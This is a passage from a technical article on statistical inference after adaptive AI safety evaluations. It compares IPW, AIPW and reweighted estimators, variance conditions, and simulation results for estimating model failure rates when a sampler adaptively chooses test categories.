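A normal interval rests on a central limit theorem, and the theorem for sequences of this kind has two main requirements. Bibaut and Kallus (2024), in *Demistifying Inference after Adaptive Experiments*, set them out: no single term may dominate the sum, and the total conditional variance must be predictable. In symbols, with

$$V_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathrm{Var}\big(\hat\Gamma_t \mid H^{t-1}\big),$$

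the ratio $V_T / E[V_T]$ has to approach 1 as the evaluation grows. In words, nearly every long run must end up with about the same total variance as the average run.

In the running example, the ratio is 0.4 if A leads and 1.6 if it trails. Running 200,000 tests in the same proportions would not change either figure. More data shrinks the standard error in both cases, but it stays about twice as large when A trails.

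The problem is unpredictable sampling probabilities, not small ones. *Statistical Inference for Misspecified Contextual Bandits* (Guo and Xu, 2026) proves that a suitably weighted estimate is asymptotically normal if the inverse probabilities stabilize after scaling by a schedule fixed in advance. A category's sampling probability could fall like $1/\sqrt{t}$ and still meet this condition, because the variance would grow predictably. The running example does not meet it, even though no probability ever drops below 0.1, because we cannot know in advance whether A's probability will be 0.9 or 0.1.

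Li and Zhao give two simple ways to satisfy the condition when the sampling probabilities have a fixed lower bound. Either the inverse probabilities vary less and less from run to run, or they depend only on recent tests. In the second case, a category's sampling probability can keep rising and falling indefinitely, but these swings average out within a single run. In the running example, by contrast, the results of the first 100 tests fix every later probability. *Design Stability in Adaptive Experiments* (2025) likewise proves a central limit theorem for the AIPW estimate when the design is stable.

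If one family failed more often, it would show the higher failure rate in almost every run after a long enough first stage, and $V_T$ would settle, but safety evaluations may not have the budget for that. With about 50 tests of each family, a family that fails 10% of the time would still show more failures than one that fails 15% of the time in over a fifth of runs. Hadad and colleagues similarly note that people use adaptive experiments when data are expensive, so they rarely collect much more data after the sampling probabilities have converged.

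The condition is easy to overlook in practice. *Chatbot Arena* (2024), which describes a public platform for ranking language models by people's votes, uses an IPW average to estimate how often one model beats another. It then builds normal intervals under "the appropriate regularity conditions", which must include variance convergence. This condition is perhaps less of a worry there than in a search for failures, since the platform's sampling rule favours pairs whose intervals would shrink most, rather than pairs that have produced a particular result.

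### Why dividing by the standard error is not enough

We could estimate a separate standard error for each run, which would be small when A leads and large when A trails. The estimate's error divided by its estimated standard error is called a studentized statistic. Using it would solve the problem if a coin toss had decided which family got the extra tests, because each run would then be judged against the right spread.

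But the sampler's choices depend on A's early results, which also contribute to the error. In leading runs, the estimate is on average 1.2 points too high and the standard error is 2.7 points, so the average studentized error is about +0.44. In trailing runs, the estimate is on average 1.2 points too low and the standard error is 5.4 points, so the average studentized error is about −0.22. The average of the two is +0.11, even though the estimate itself is unbiased.

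How much this matters depends on the early results' share of the data. Bibaut and Kallus study a two-stage design much like the running example, with two equally good options. If the first stage stays short while the second grows, the IPW estimate tends to a mixture of two normal distributions. The plain average divided by its standard error is still normal in large samples, because the first stage contributes almost nothing to the final error. When the first stage takes up half the experiment, this ratio is no longer normal either.

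Hadad and colleagues simulated the half-and-half case with the same sampling probabilities as the running example. Each run had one million draws, and both options had normally distributed outcomes with mean 0 and variance 1. Over one million replications, the IPW estimate was centred on the true value but had visibly heavier tails than a normal curve with the same mean and variance. Studentizing removed most of the difference. They describe the remaining departure from normality as "relatively small", but say it shows that self-normalization alone is not sufficient.

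In the large-sample limit of this design, the studentized IPW error exceeds +1.645 in about 5.9% of runs and falls below −1.645 in about 4.1%, a small departure from the 5% each that a normal distribution would give. The excess on one side offsets the shortfall on the other, so a two-sided interval keeps its coverage. This example alone therefore does not justify rejecting the IPW interval.

That example is mild, though. In another simulation, Hadad and colleagues ran a form of Thompson sampling on three equally good options, with a lower limit on the sampling probability that fell to roughly 1 in 10,000 by the end. The studentized error of the AIPW estimate was far from normally distributed.

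The simulation also had a million draws and continuous outcomes, so the standard error estimated from each run was almost exact. With 200 tests and a true failure rate of 10%, the estimate is much less reliable. Suppose A trails after 4 failures in the first half and has none in the second. The IPW estimate is then 4% with an estimated standard error of 2.0 points, and the 95% interval runs from 0.1% to 7.9%, which excludes the true 10%. A single failure in the second half would have raised the estimate to 9% and the standard error to 5.3 points.

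The interval misses in this way whenever A has no second-half failures and at most 5 in the first half, which happens in about three in ten trailing runs. So the standard error is most misleading in the runs where the estimate is too low. For an evaluator with a small budget and rare failures, this is a much bigger problem than the slight asymmetry in the million-draw simulation.

### How much a prediction can save

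Augmentation is the standard remedy for the high variance of IPW, but in the running example it lowers the standard errors only from 2.7 to 2.6 points and from 5.4 to 5.2. If the evaluator uses the same prediction $m$ for every test in the category, the variance of an AIPW term is

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{e_t} + (m-p)^2\,\frac{1-e_t}{e_t}.$$

Setting $m = 0$ gives the IPW variance. Setting $m = p$ removes the second part, and no other constant prediction gives a lower variance. This reduces the IPW variance by a fraction $p(1-e_t)/(1-p\,e_t)$, or roughly $p$ when the sampling probability is small. With a 10% failure rate and a sampling probability of 0.1, the variance falls from 0.99 to 0.90. With a 1% failure rate, the reduction is about 1%.

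A constant above $2p$ is worse than no prediction. A running average can easily exceed $2p$ early on, since it is 100% for a category whose first test fails.

Augmentation reduces variance far more when outcomes are large compared with their spread. Suppose a judge gave scores averaging 7 out of 10, with a standard deviation of 1. At a sampling probability of 0.1, the variance of an IPW term would be 451, and predicting 7 every time would cut it to 10. For rare failures, predicting 10% for every test removes little of the variance, because nearly all of the uncertainty is about which tests will fail, and a constant prediction doesn't distinguish between them.

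The same arithmetic gives evaluators who use plain IPW a reason to count failures rather than passes. At a sampling probability of 0.1, an IPW term for a 90% pass rate has a variance of 8.19, more than eight times that for the 10% failure rate, although each rate is 1 minus the other. AIPW gives equivalent answers for both if evaluators also convert the prediction.

To save more, the evaluator needs predictions that differ from test to test. Let $m(x)$ be the predicted probability that the model fails test $x$, and $\bar m$ the average prediction over the whole category. The term becomes

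$$\bar m + \frac{I_t}{e_t}\,\big(Y_t - m(X_t)\big),$$

where $X_t$ is the test that was run. If the predictions are well calibrated, so that tests with a predicted probability of 30% do fail 30% of the time, the variance falls to $(1-\rho^2)\,p(1-p)/e_t$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between prediction and outcome. Many recent methods for combining a few expensive labels with many cheap predictions have this form. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) notes that their estimators closely resemble AIPW.

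Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, derive the same factor for ordinary random samples, where a correlation of $\rho$ cuts the number of labels needed by a fraction of about $\rho^2$. For a yes-or-no predictor, they calculate $\rho$ from the failure rate, the sensitivity (the share of failures it flags) and the specificity (the share of passes it does not flag). Their formula gives the following savings for a predictor that flags 80% of failures.

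| True failure rate | Specificity | Reduction in variance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95% | 46% |
| 10% | 99% | 69% |
| 1% | 95% | 10% |
| 1% | 99% | 35% |

False alarms matter more as the failure rate falls. At a 1% failure rate and 95% specificity, about six in seven flagged tests are passes.

Whether an evaluator can get such a predictor depends on what makes the tests expensive. If the model's responses are cheap and human grading is the main cost, an automatic judge can grade every response in the pool, and the evaluator can then use the human grades to correct the judge's errors. If running the test is the main cost, as it may be for long agentic tasks, the predictor has to work from the prompt or task description alone and will probably be much less accurate.

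In *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*, adding a language model's judgements to the human votes gave narrower intervals than IPW on the votes alone at every level of exploration. In *Prediction-Powered Active Testing*, Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues (2026) used a method that samples individual test items adaptively and obtained better estimates of a model's error in regression and image classification.

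Ashouritaklimi and colleagues also show that a correction based on predictions can raise the variance if it is too large. They multiply the correction by a constant $\lambda$, which leaves the estimate unbiased if $\lambda$ is chosen in advance. As a rough guide, the full correction ($\lambda = 1$) reduces the variance when the uncorrected estimate and the correction term have a correlation above 0.5, and half the correction does so when the correlation is above 0.25. Estimating $\lambda$ from the same data introduces some bias, which disappears in large samples.

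Good predictions lower the AIPW standard error, but it remains erratic from run to run. In the running example, the 46% reduction in the table would lower it to about 1.9 points when A leads and 3.8 when A trails. The second figure is still twice the first because the predictions do not change the factor $1/e_t$. Evening out the two kinds of run requires evaluation weights, which change how much each term counts in the average.

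## Reweighting the terms to steady the variance

Hadad and colleagues keep the AIPW terms but give less weight to those from times when the category was unlikely to be sampled, because those terms are noisier.

### The estimator and its interval

Let $h_t$ be the evaluation weight of test $t$. The reweighted AIPW estimate of a category's failure rate is

$$\hat p_h = \frac{\sum_{t=1}^{T} h_t\,\hat\Gamma_t^{\mathrm{AIPW}}}{\sum_{t=1}^{T} h_t},$$

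with estimated variance

$$\hat V_h = \frac{\sum_{t=1}^{T} h_t^2\,\big(\hat\Gamma_t^{\mathrm{AIPW}} - \hat p_h\big)^2}{\big(\sum_{t=1}^{T} h_t\big)^2}.$$

The 95% interval is $\hat p_h \pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat V_h}$. Equal weights give the ordinary AIPW estimate.

The weight $h_t$ may depend on everything up to test $t-1$, but not on test $t$. Given the history, the weight is fixed, so the weighted error $h_t(\hat\Gamma_t - p)$ still has mean zero. But the divisor $\sum h_t$ now depends on the early results, and the plain rate was biased because its divisor also depended on the results.

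This affects the estimate more than the interval. When we divide the error by its estimated standard error, the sum of the weights cancels:

$$\frac{\hat p_h - p}{\sqrt{\hat V_h}} = \frac{\sum_t h_t(\hat\Gamma_t - p)}{\sqrt{\sum_t h_t^2(\hat\Gamma_t - \hat p_h)^2}}.$$

The numerator on the right has mean zero. If its variance is also predictable, the ratio is approximately standard normal in large samples and the interval has the right coverage, even though the estimate has some bias.

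### What the weights have to satisfy

When the prediction is correct, the weighted term $h_t\hat\Gamma_t$ has conditional variance $p(1-p)\,h_t^2/e_t$, so $h_t^2/e_t$ appears in all three conditions that Hadad and colleagues place on the weights.

The "infinite sampling" condition requires the information about the category to grow without limit:

$$\Big(\sum_t h_t\Big)^2 \Big/\; E\Big[\sum_t h_t^2/e_t\Big] \to \infty.$$

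With equal weights and a constant sampling probability $e$, the left side is $Te$, the expected number of tests in the category. If a sampler stops testing a category after a few tests, this condition fails for any choice of weights.

Variance convergence, which the ordinary AIPW estimate fails in the running example, has the same form as before but now includes the weights:

$$\sum_t h_t^2/e_t \;\Big/\; E\Big[\sum_t h_t^2/e_t\Big] \to 1.$$

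The last condition, bounded moments, prevents a few terms from dominating the sum. For some $\delta > 0$,

$$\sum_t h_t^{2+\delta}/e_t^{1+\delta} \;\Big/\; E\Big[\sum_t h_t^2/e_t\Big]^{1+\delta/2} \to 0.$$

Under the theorem, if the weights meet all three conditions, the reweighted estimate converges to the true rate and the ratio above converges to a standard normal distribution. The theorem also assumes independent draws from one unchanging distribution, sampling probabilities above zero, and a bounded prediction that converges. Either the prediction must converge to the true rate, or the sampling probability must also converge. A running average of the category's outcomes converges to the true rate as long as the sampler keeps returning to the category.

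### Spending a fixed budget of variance

The simplest way to make $\sum h_t^2/e_t$ predictable is to make it equal 1 in every run. Hadad and colleagues treat this total as a budget and spend part of it on each test. If $\lambda_t$ is the share of the remaining budget that goes to test $t$, the weight solves

$$\frac{h_t^2}{e_t} = \lambda_t\Big(1 - \sum_{s<t}\frac{h_s^2}{e_s}\Big).$$

Setting $\lambda_T = 1$ makes the last test use whatever is left of the budget. This is called a stick-breaking procedure because each test breaks a piece off what remains of a stick of length 1. The variance condition then holds exactly for every sample size, and the analyst can still choose how quickly to use the budget.

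**Constant allocation** spends the same amount on every test. With 200 tests, the first takes 1/200 of the budget, the second takes 1/199 of the remaining 199/200, and so on, so $\lambda_t = 1/(T-t+1)$. The weights are

$$h_t = \sqrt{e_t/T}.$$

This rule comes from *Statistical Inference for the Mean Outcome Under a Possibly Non-Unique Optimal Treatment Strategy*, which Luedtke and van der Laan published in 2016. They wanted to estimate how patients would fare on average if each received the best treatment for someone with their characteristics. When two treatments are equally good, no single treatment rule is best, which causes much the same trouble as tied categories do in an adaptive evaluation. To solve this, they divided each term by an estimate of its conditional standard deviation. For the rate in one category, that standard deviation is proportional to $1/\sqrt{e_t}$, so dividing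 by it means multiplying by $\sqrt{e_t}$.

Constant allocation steadies the variance but does not minimize it. If we ignored the variance condition, the most precise weights would be proportional to $e_t$, because each term's variance is proportional to $1/e_t$. An evaluator can calculate those weights as the tests arrive, but $\sum h_t^2/e_t$ then equals $\sum e_t$, which depends on how the sampler behaves. To rescale that total to 1, the evaluator would have to allocate the fraction $e_t/\sum_{s\ge t} e_s$ of the remaining total at each step, which requires knowing the future sampling probabilities.

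The **two-point rule** approximates that share by averaging two guesses about the future:

$$\lambda_t = e_t\,\frac{1}{T-t+1} + (1-e_t)\,\frac{t^{-\alpha}}{t^{-\alpha} + \dfrac{T^{1-\alpha}-t^{1-\alpha}}{1-\alpha}}.$$

The first fraction is the right share if the sampler will keep choosing this category almost every time. The second is approximately right if the sampling probability will fall as fast as its lower limit allows, in proportion to $t^{-\alpha}$. The rule gives the first fraction a weight of $e_t$ because, under Thompson sampling, $e_t$ is the current probability that this category is the best one. In a search for failures, the best category is the one that fails most often.

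In an evaluation with 1,000 tests and $\alpha = 0.7$, 10% of the budget would go to the first 100 tests under the first guess and about 44% under the second. If a category is likely to become rare in the sample, it makes sense to use most of its budget while it is still tested often. If the lower limit does not fall over time, $\alpha$ is 0 and the two fractions are equal. The two-point rule then reduces to constant allocation, as it would in the running example.

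### What the evaluator must fix or know

The evaluator has to know the sampling probabilities, which enter both the AIPW terms and the weights. The number of tests must also be set in advance, because the theorem covers an interval calculated once, at the planned end, and doesn't apply if the evaluator stops when the interval looks good. This requirement is easy to overlook with constant allocation, where the factor $1/\sqrt{T}$ cancels out of the estimate and the evaluator could update it after every test.

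The sampling probability also needs a lower limit. Hadad and colleagues prove that budget-based weights meet all three conditions if

$$e_t \ge C\,t^{-\alpha}, \qquad 0 \le \alpha < 1,$$

for some positive constant $C$, and if the spending rate stays within two bounds. It must never fall below the rate for constant allocation, which rules out saving most of the budget for the end. It also has an upper bound proportional to $e_t$, which prevents an improbable test from taking too much of the budget. Constant allocation and the two-point rule both satisfy these bounds.

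The limit on $\alpha$ excludes samplers that are very efficient at finding the best category, since these test the others only about $\log T$ times. But a sampler can meet the condition and still test some categories very few times. With three categories, $\alpha = 0.7$ and $C = 1/3$, a category that stays at the lower limit throughout a 200-test evaluation gets four or five tests on average. The theorem describes what happens as the number of tests grows, so it is not reliable for a category with so few tests.

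### The running example with constant allocation

In the running example, tests in the first half have weights proportional to $\sqrt{0.5}$, or 0.71. In the second half, the weights are proportional to 0.95 if A leads and 0.32 if it trails. The first half therefore supplies 43% of the total weight when A leads and 69% when it trails. When A trails, a second-half failure raises the estimate by about 3.1 percentage points, instead of the 5 it would add under IPW.

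The next table compares three choices of weights, with a correct prediction and the stage sizes again fixed at their expected values.

| Weights proportional to | Standard error, A leading (points) | Standard error, A trailing (points) | Root mean squared error, all runs (points) | Bias (points) | Total variance relative to its average, leading / trailing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary AIPW) | 2.6 | 5.2 | 4.1 | 0 | 0.4 / 1.6 |
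| $\sqrt{e_t}$ (constant allocation) | 2.6 | 4.1 | 3.4 | −0.3 | 1 / 1 |
| $e_t$ | 2.5 | 3.9 | 3.3 | −0.6 | 1.4 / 0.6 |

The last column is the ratio in the variance condition. Constant allocation equalizes the variance of the numerator in the studentized ratio across the two kinds of run. The standard error still differs between them, as it should, because a trailing run contains less information about A.

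The bias comes from the first half, where A's observed rate is on average 2.4 points too high when A leads and 2.4 points too low when it trails. With constant allocation, the leading runs retain 43% of that error, or +1.0 point, and the trailing runs retain 69%, or −1.6 points. The average error is −0.3 points, about half the bias of the plain rate.

Weights proportional to $e_t$ bring back nearly all of the plain rate's bias. Each AIPW term divides the outcome by $e_t$, and a weight of $e_t$ undoes the division. Every test of A then counts equally, as it does in the plain rate, but the divisor is the sum of the sampling probabilities instead of the number of tests. That sum is 140 in leading runs and 60 in trailing runs, so the first half supplies 36% and 83% of the weight, respectively, and the errors are +0.8 and −2.0 points.

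Constant allocation lies between IPW and the plain rate. In a trailing run, a test of A from the second half counts five times as much as one from the first half under IPW, 2.2 times as much under constant allocation, and just as much in the plain rate.

In this design, an evaluator can't choose weights that both remove the bias and steady the variance. To remove the bias, the weights must have the same total in every run. The first-half weights are already the same in every run, because the evaluator sets them before either family leads, so the second-half total would have to be the same too. But A's second-half terms have nine times the variance when A trails, so the overall variance would still depend on which family led.

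Fixing the weights in advance is still a reasonable compromise when the estimate must be unbiased. Giving the first half 74% of the weight in every run would lower the root mean squared error from 4.1 to 3.6 points, although that split is best only if A leads half the time.

For the interval, the studentized error matters more than the bias. Its average was above zero with ordinary IPW. With constant allocation, it averages about +0.4 in leading runs and −0.4 in trailing runs, and the two cancel. Each half of the evaluation contributes the same variance to the numerator whichever family leads, so the studentized error is normal in large samples. A one-sided 5% test then rejects 5% of the time in either direction. Hadad and colleagues confirmed this in their million-draw version of the design.

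The correction works only on average over all runs. If we treat the errors as normal and the variance as known, the 95% interval lies entirely below the true rate in about 4.5% of the runs where A trails, and entirely above it in about 0.5%. For the plain rate, the figures were 4.9% and 0.1%. Reweighting therefore helps little here if an evaluator wants an upper limit on the failure rate of a category that the sampler chose less often.

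### A simpler version for a single category

Hadad and colleagues also describe an estimator that needs no prediction:

$$\frac{\sum_t h_t\,\dfrac{I_t}{e_t}\,Y_t}{\sum_t h_t\,\dfrac{I_t}{e_t}}.$$

With constant allocation, this is a weighted average of the tests in the category, each with weight $1/\sqrt{e_t}$. It is asymptotically normal under the same conditions, and it performed almost identically to the reweighted AIPW estimate in their experiments. It also always lies between 0% and 100%, whereas an AIPW estimate can be negative because a single pass at a low sampling probability produces a large negative term if the prediction is above zero.

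In the run where A trails after 4 failures in the first half and has none in the second, the IPW interval missed the true rate of 10%. With 50 tests of A in the first half and 10 in the second, this version gives a weighted average of 5.5% with a standard error of 2.7 points. Its interval runs from 0.2% to 10.9%, which includes the true rate.

With only 3 first-half failures, the new interval would also miss, because its upper end would be 8.8%. At these stage sizes, misses of this kind occur in roughly one in six trailing runs, compared with three in ten for IPW, so coverage in those runs is still far below 95%. Reweighting makes the variance more predictable, but it cannot correct for failures that the sampler never observed.

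The AIPW form is more useful when the prediction varies from test to test or when the reported quantity combines several categories. Its theorem requires the prediction to converge to the true rate if the sampling probabilities don't converge, but for rare failures a wrong prediction adds little variance. In the running example, constant allocation with a correct prediction gives the numerator a variance of 0.090 in every run. If the prediction is always zero, the variance is 0.093 when A leads and 0.097 when it trails.

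### Reporting a difference between categories

One way to estimate how much more often the model fails in family A than in family B is to estimate each rate with its own weights, subtract the rate for B from the rate for A, and add the two estimated variances. The evaluator can add the variances because each test comes from only one family, and Hadad and colleagues prove that the two studentized errors are independent in large samples.

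The proof requires the ratio of the two estimated variances to settle on a fixed value, but in the running example the ratio depends on which family leads. A's variance is about 0.4 times B's when A leads and 2.6 times B's when A trails. The interval for the difference is still valid in this example, but only because the families are interchangeable. The distribution of errors when A leads mirrors the distribution when B leads, and together they form a normal curve. An evaluator could not rely on this with three categories or unequal failure rates.

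The other method is to subtract first. Each test yields one term for the difference, $\hat\Gamma_t(A) - \hat\Gamma_t(B)$, and a single set of weights applies to these terms. Their variance is roughly proportional to

$$\frac{1}{e_t(A)} + \frac{1}{e_t(B)},$$

so constant allocation uses weights proportional to 1 over the square root of this sum. No condition on the ratio of variances is necessary.

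This method suits the running example well. The sum is 4 in the first half and 11.1 in the second, whichever family leads, because a change of leader only swaps the two sampling probabilities. The variance is therefore predictable even with equal weights. The weights for constant allocation are also known before the evaluation begins, so they introduce no bias.

Using a single set of weights for both families loses some precision. The standard error of the difference is 5.8 points with equal weights and 5.3 with constant allocation, compared with 4.9 for separate estimates. Separate weights can emphasize the second half for the leading family and the first half for the trailing one, while a single set must weight both families the same way. Hadad and colleagues likewise found that separate estimates had more power to detect a difference, and used them in their main experiments.

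To compare many categories, Li and Zhao construct joint confidence sets from unweighted AIPW estimates. For each test, they collect the terms for all categories into a vector, then estimate the covariance from how these vectors vary across tests. The sets are conservative, though less so in the version that removes the variation explained by the predictions. Because this approach uses no evaluation weights, it depends on the sampler to keep the variance predictable.

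### Reporting a deployment-weighted rate

The same choice arises for a deployment-weighted failure rate $\sum_j q_j p_j$, where $q_j$ is the share of traffic in category $j$. The evaluator can combine separate category estimates, with estimated variance $\sum_j q_j^2 \hat V_j$. As with a difference, this requires the relative sizes of the variances to stabilize, at least among the categories that contribute noticeably to the total.

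Alternatively, the evaluator can form one term per test, $\sum_j q_j\hat\Gamma_t(j)$, and weight it by 1 over the square root of

$$\sum_j \frac{q_j^2}{e_t(j)}.$$

Hadad and colleagues' general theorem covers targets of this kind. It requires only that this combined variance be predictable, which the weights guarantee up to differences in the categories' outcome variances.

Separate estimates and a single set of weights give almost the same precision when one category dominates the traffic. If family A makes up 90% of deployment and family B 10%, separate estimates have a standard error of 2.3 points when A leads and 3.7 when it trails, while a single set of weights gives 2.4 and 3.7. When traffic is more evenly divided, separate estimates have a larger advantage in precision, but their extra assumption also matters more.

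Both methods treat the traffic shares as known. If the evaluator estimates the shares from a sample of user requests, the interval also needs to include the uncertainty in those estimates.

### When the sampling depends on features of the test

So far the sampler has chosen among categories using only past results, but some evaluations also use features of the current test. For example, an evaluator might draw a harmful request at random from a fixed pool, note its topic and language, and then choose an attack technique based on what has worked on similar requests. Here the categories are the techniques, and the sampling probability $e_t(x, w)$ depends on the request's features $x$ as well as the technique $w$. Statisticians call the features the context and such a sampler a contextual bandit.

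If the weights depend on the current request's features, the reweighted average can be biased. Suppose a technique succeeds on 5% of requests in one language and 15% in another, and the two languages are equally common, so the true average is 10%. The sampler has learned to use the technique with probability 0.1 in the first language and 0.9 in the second. Weighting each term by the square root of its own sampling probability gives the second language three times the weight of the first, which raises the average to 12.5%, an error that more data would not reduce.

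Zhan, Hadad and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Policy Evaluation via Adaptive Weighting with Data from Contextual Bandits*, offer two solutions. They estimate the average outcome under a stated policy $\pi(x,w)$, meaning a rule that gives the probability of each choice for each set of features. In the attack example, the policy could be to use one technique on every request, or to use several in proportions that depend on the topic. The variance of a term is roughly proportional to

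$$\sum_w \frac{\pi(x,w)^2}{e_t(x,w)}.$$

Their "non-contextual" weights average this quantity over the features, so all requests at a given step have the same weight. Their "contextual" weights keep it separate for each set of features, but divide by the total weight for that set. Each language in the example would then count for half the average, as it should.

Contextual weights waste less data than a single weight for each step. In one example, the treatment of interest is best in a context that makes up 60% of cases and worse in four rarer ones. The sampler learns to use it in the common context and avoid it elsewhere, so late observations become more precise in the common context and less precise in the others. A single weight for each step has to discount all the late observations, including the precise ones from the common context.

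But the guarantee is weaker than in the case without features. For non-contextual weights, Zhan and colleagues prove normality only if the lower limit on the sampling probability falls more slowly than $1/\sqrt{t}$ and the inverse sampling probabilities converge to their averages over repeated runs. A greedy sampler with tied options violates the second requirement, and ties were the reason for introducing the weights. The difficulty arises because failure rates also differ between requests, so the formula matches a term's variance only up to a constant factor, and fixing the formula's total does not fix the total variance.

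Contextual weights require even more stability, and their theorem covers only discrete features and policies that always make the same choice. In the paper's simulation where the options did not truly differ, only the non-contextual weights achieved nominal coverage.

*Post-Contextual-Bandit Inference* (Bibaut, Chambaz and colleagues, 2021) estimates the variance directly instead of relying on a formula that approximates it. Before each test, the method uses the earlier tests to estimate the variance of the next term under the current sampling rule. Those tests came from older rules, so each one counts in proportion to its probability under the current rule divided by its probability under the rule at the time. The square root of the variance estimate is the estimated standard deviation $\hat\sigma_t$, and the weight is $1/\hat\sigma_t$. This is Luedtke and van der Laan's idea, except that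 the evaluator now has to learn the standard deviation from the data.

If those estimates are consistent and the sampling probability falls no faster than $1/\sqrt{t}$, the studentized error is asymptotically normal, even if the outcome model is wrong and the sampling probabilities never converge. This restores the guarantee that the earlier method gave in the setting without features. But proving that the standard deviation estimates are consistent requires more exploration, with the sampling probability falling no faster than about $t^{-1/3}$. The limit is stricter for complicated sampling rules or slowly converging outcome models. Bibaut and colleagues tested their intervals on 57 datasets and found better coverage than with any of the alternatives they tried.

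### Estimating how features affect failure

An evaluator may also want to know how the failure rate changes with a feature, such as the length of a conversation or the number of tools an agent can use. Zhang, Janson and Murphy (2021), in *Statistical Inference with M-Estimators on Adaptively Collected Data*, extend the weights to regression models, including logistic regression for pass-or-fail outcomes. An M-estimator chooses the parameters that maximize a sum of scores, one for each observation. Maximum likelihood and least squares both work this way. The adaptive version multiplies each score by

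$$\sqrt{\frac{\pi^{\mathrm{sta}}(x,w)}{e_t(x,w)}},$$

where $\pi^{\mathrm{sta}}$ is a reference sampling rule that the evaluator fixes before seeing any data. The default is to choose every option with equal probability. Without features, a least-squares fit with these weights is exactly the weighted average of Hadad and colleagues, in which each test counts in proportion to $1/\sqrt{e_t}$.

The square root works here for the same reason as before. Weighting a score multiplies its variance by the square of the weight, which replaces the sampler's unpredictable probabilities in the variance with those of the reference rule. A reference rule close to the sampler's expected behavior keeps the weights near 1 and usually gives narrower intervals, but the evaluator cannot adjust the rule after seeing the results.

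Zhang and colleagues also prove that the coverage is uniform, which means that for a large enough sample it is close to its nominal level across a class of possible failure rates at once. With an ordinary large-sample theorem, the necessary sample size can depend on the true rates and could be enormous when two categories are nearly tied. An evaluator cannot know in advance how close the categories are, so the uniform guarantee is more useful in practice. The guarantee applies to all the parameters jointly, so to get an interval for a single coefficient, the evaluator has to take the range of that coefficient within the joint region, which makes the interval wider than necessary.

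The method needs stronger assumptions than a simple failure rate does. The ratio of reference to actual probabilities must stay within fixed bounds, so the sampling probability cannot fall towards zero while the reference rule stays fixed. More importantly, the outcome model must be correct. If the failure rate rises with conversation length and then levels off, a logistic regression with a single slope has no true slope to estimate. The best-fitting slope then depends on which lengths and techniques the sampler tested, so it can change from run to run.

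Guo and Xu avoid needing a correct model by defining the target as the best fit under a stated distribution of tests and estimating it with inverse-probability weights. But their method requires the sampling probabilities to stabilize, which a wrong model can also prevent. They show that common contextual algorithms such as LinUCB, which makes its choices using a linear model of the outcomes, may keep oscillating or settle on different limits in different runs when the linear model is wrong. They recommend simpler sampling rules whose probabilities change smoothly with the data. An evaluator who lets a sampler use many features of the tests may therefore be unable to determine afterwards how those features affect failure.

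## Comparing the reweighted estimate with the alternatives

Theory shows that the reweighted interval has the right coverage in large samples, but not how large the samples must be or whether the estimate is more accurate than a simpler one. Answering those questions requires simulations, in which the true value is known. In the main ones, Hadad and colleagues found that reweighting clearly improves on ordinary AIPW, but that the plain average often has a lower squared error than either.

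### The main simulations

Each simulation has three categories, and each outcome is the category's true average plus uniform noise between −1 and 1. The three averages are all 1.0 when there is no gap between categories, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 when the gap is small, and 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0 when it is large. The simulations use a modified form of Thompson sampling to find the highest average, and they keep each category's sampling probability at or above $\tfrac{1}{3}t^{-0.7}$ at draw $t$. Runs last up to 100,000 draws, and the results are averages over 100,000 runs.

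In a search for failures, the lowest category would be the kind of request the model handles best, which the sampler soon neglects.

Hadad and colleagues compared the plain average, ordinary AIPW, and reweighted AIPW with constant allocation and with the two-point rule, each with a normal interval. They also put a confidence sequence around the plain average, whose intervals remain valid whenever the evaluator stops. They helped the confidence sequence by giving it the true range and variance of the outcomes and tuning it to be tightest at the number of tests they expected in the lowest category.

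The results for the lowest category were as follows.

| Method | Bias | Root-mean-square error | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average, normal interval | Downward, worst with a small gap | Often the lowest, especially with a large gap | Coverage far too low with no gap or a small gap |
| Ordinary AIPW | None | High | Wide; studentized errors far from normal with no gap |
| Constant allocation | Small | Lower than ordinary AIPW | Roughly correct coverage |
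| Two-point rule | Small | Lower than constant allocation | Roughly correct coverage, narrower than constant allocation |
| Plain average, confidence sequence | As for the plain average | As for the plain average | Coverage above the nominal level; often wide |

The plain average's bias peaks when the gap is small. With no gap, the sampler drops the category in some runs after early bad luck, and the estimate stays too low. In other runs it tests the category heavily and the estimate is nearly unbiased, so the average bias is small even though the interval often misses the true rate. With a small gap, the sampler usually tests the lowest category for a while and then drops it, which produces the largest bias. With a large gap, it drops the category almost at once. Most of the category's tests then come from the start of the run, before the sampler has adapted much, so the bias is smaller.

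The choice of method hardly matters for the highest category. Whenever there was a gap, every method estimated that category's average with negligible bias and a small error, and coverage was roughly correct in long runs. Almost all the difficulty in estimating the difference between the highest and lowest categories therefore comes from the lowest.

For similar applications, Hadad and colleagues recommend either the two-point rule or the plain average with a confidence sequence. The two-point rule gives narrower intervals, but it requires known sampling probabilities that don't fall too fast, and its interval is valid only at the planned end. The confidence sequence works with any sampler, even a deterministic one, but requires a known range or a bound on the variance of the outcomes. A pass-or-fail test meets this requirement because its outcome is 0 or 1.

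### Why the least-tested category gains most

We can see the effect of the weights by asking how many ordinary tests would give the same precision. If the prediction is correct, that number is

$$\frac{\big(\sum_t h_t\big)^2}{\sum_t h_t^2/e_t}.$$

If a category's sampling probability stays at the lower limit for all 100,000 draws, the sampler tests it about 34 times. With equal weights, as in ordinary AIPW, the estimate is only as precise as one from 18 ordinary tests. Constant allocation raises this to 25, and weights proportional to $e_t$ raise it to 34. The two-point rule comes close to 34 in this case because one of its two scenarios for future draws is that the sampling probability keeps falling along the lower limit.

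Equal weights do badly because they give almost no weight to the informative early draws and half the total weight to the last 50,000, in which the sampler tests this category only about seven times. Each of those tests has a huge inverse-propensity factor.

In the large-gap simulation, the lowest category received about 50 tests instead of 34 because the sampler starts with fairly even probabilities. The extra tests barely help ordinary AIPW. If they all came from the first few dozen draws, those draws would have less than 0.1% of the total weight. The plain average counts all 50 tests equally and has little bias, so its squared error is hard to beat.

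The sampling probability for the highest category is close to 1 during most of the run, so all the weighting rules give nearly equal weights and there is little room to improve the estimate.

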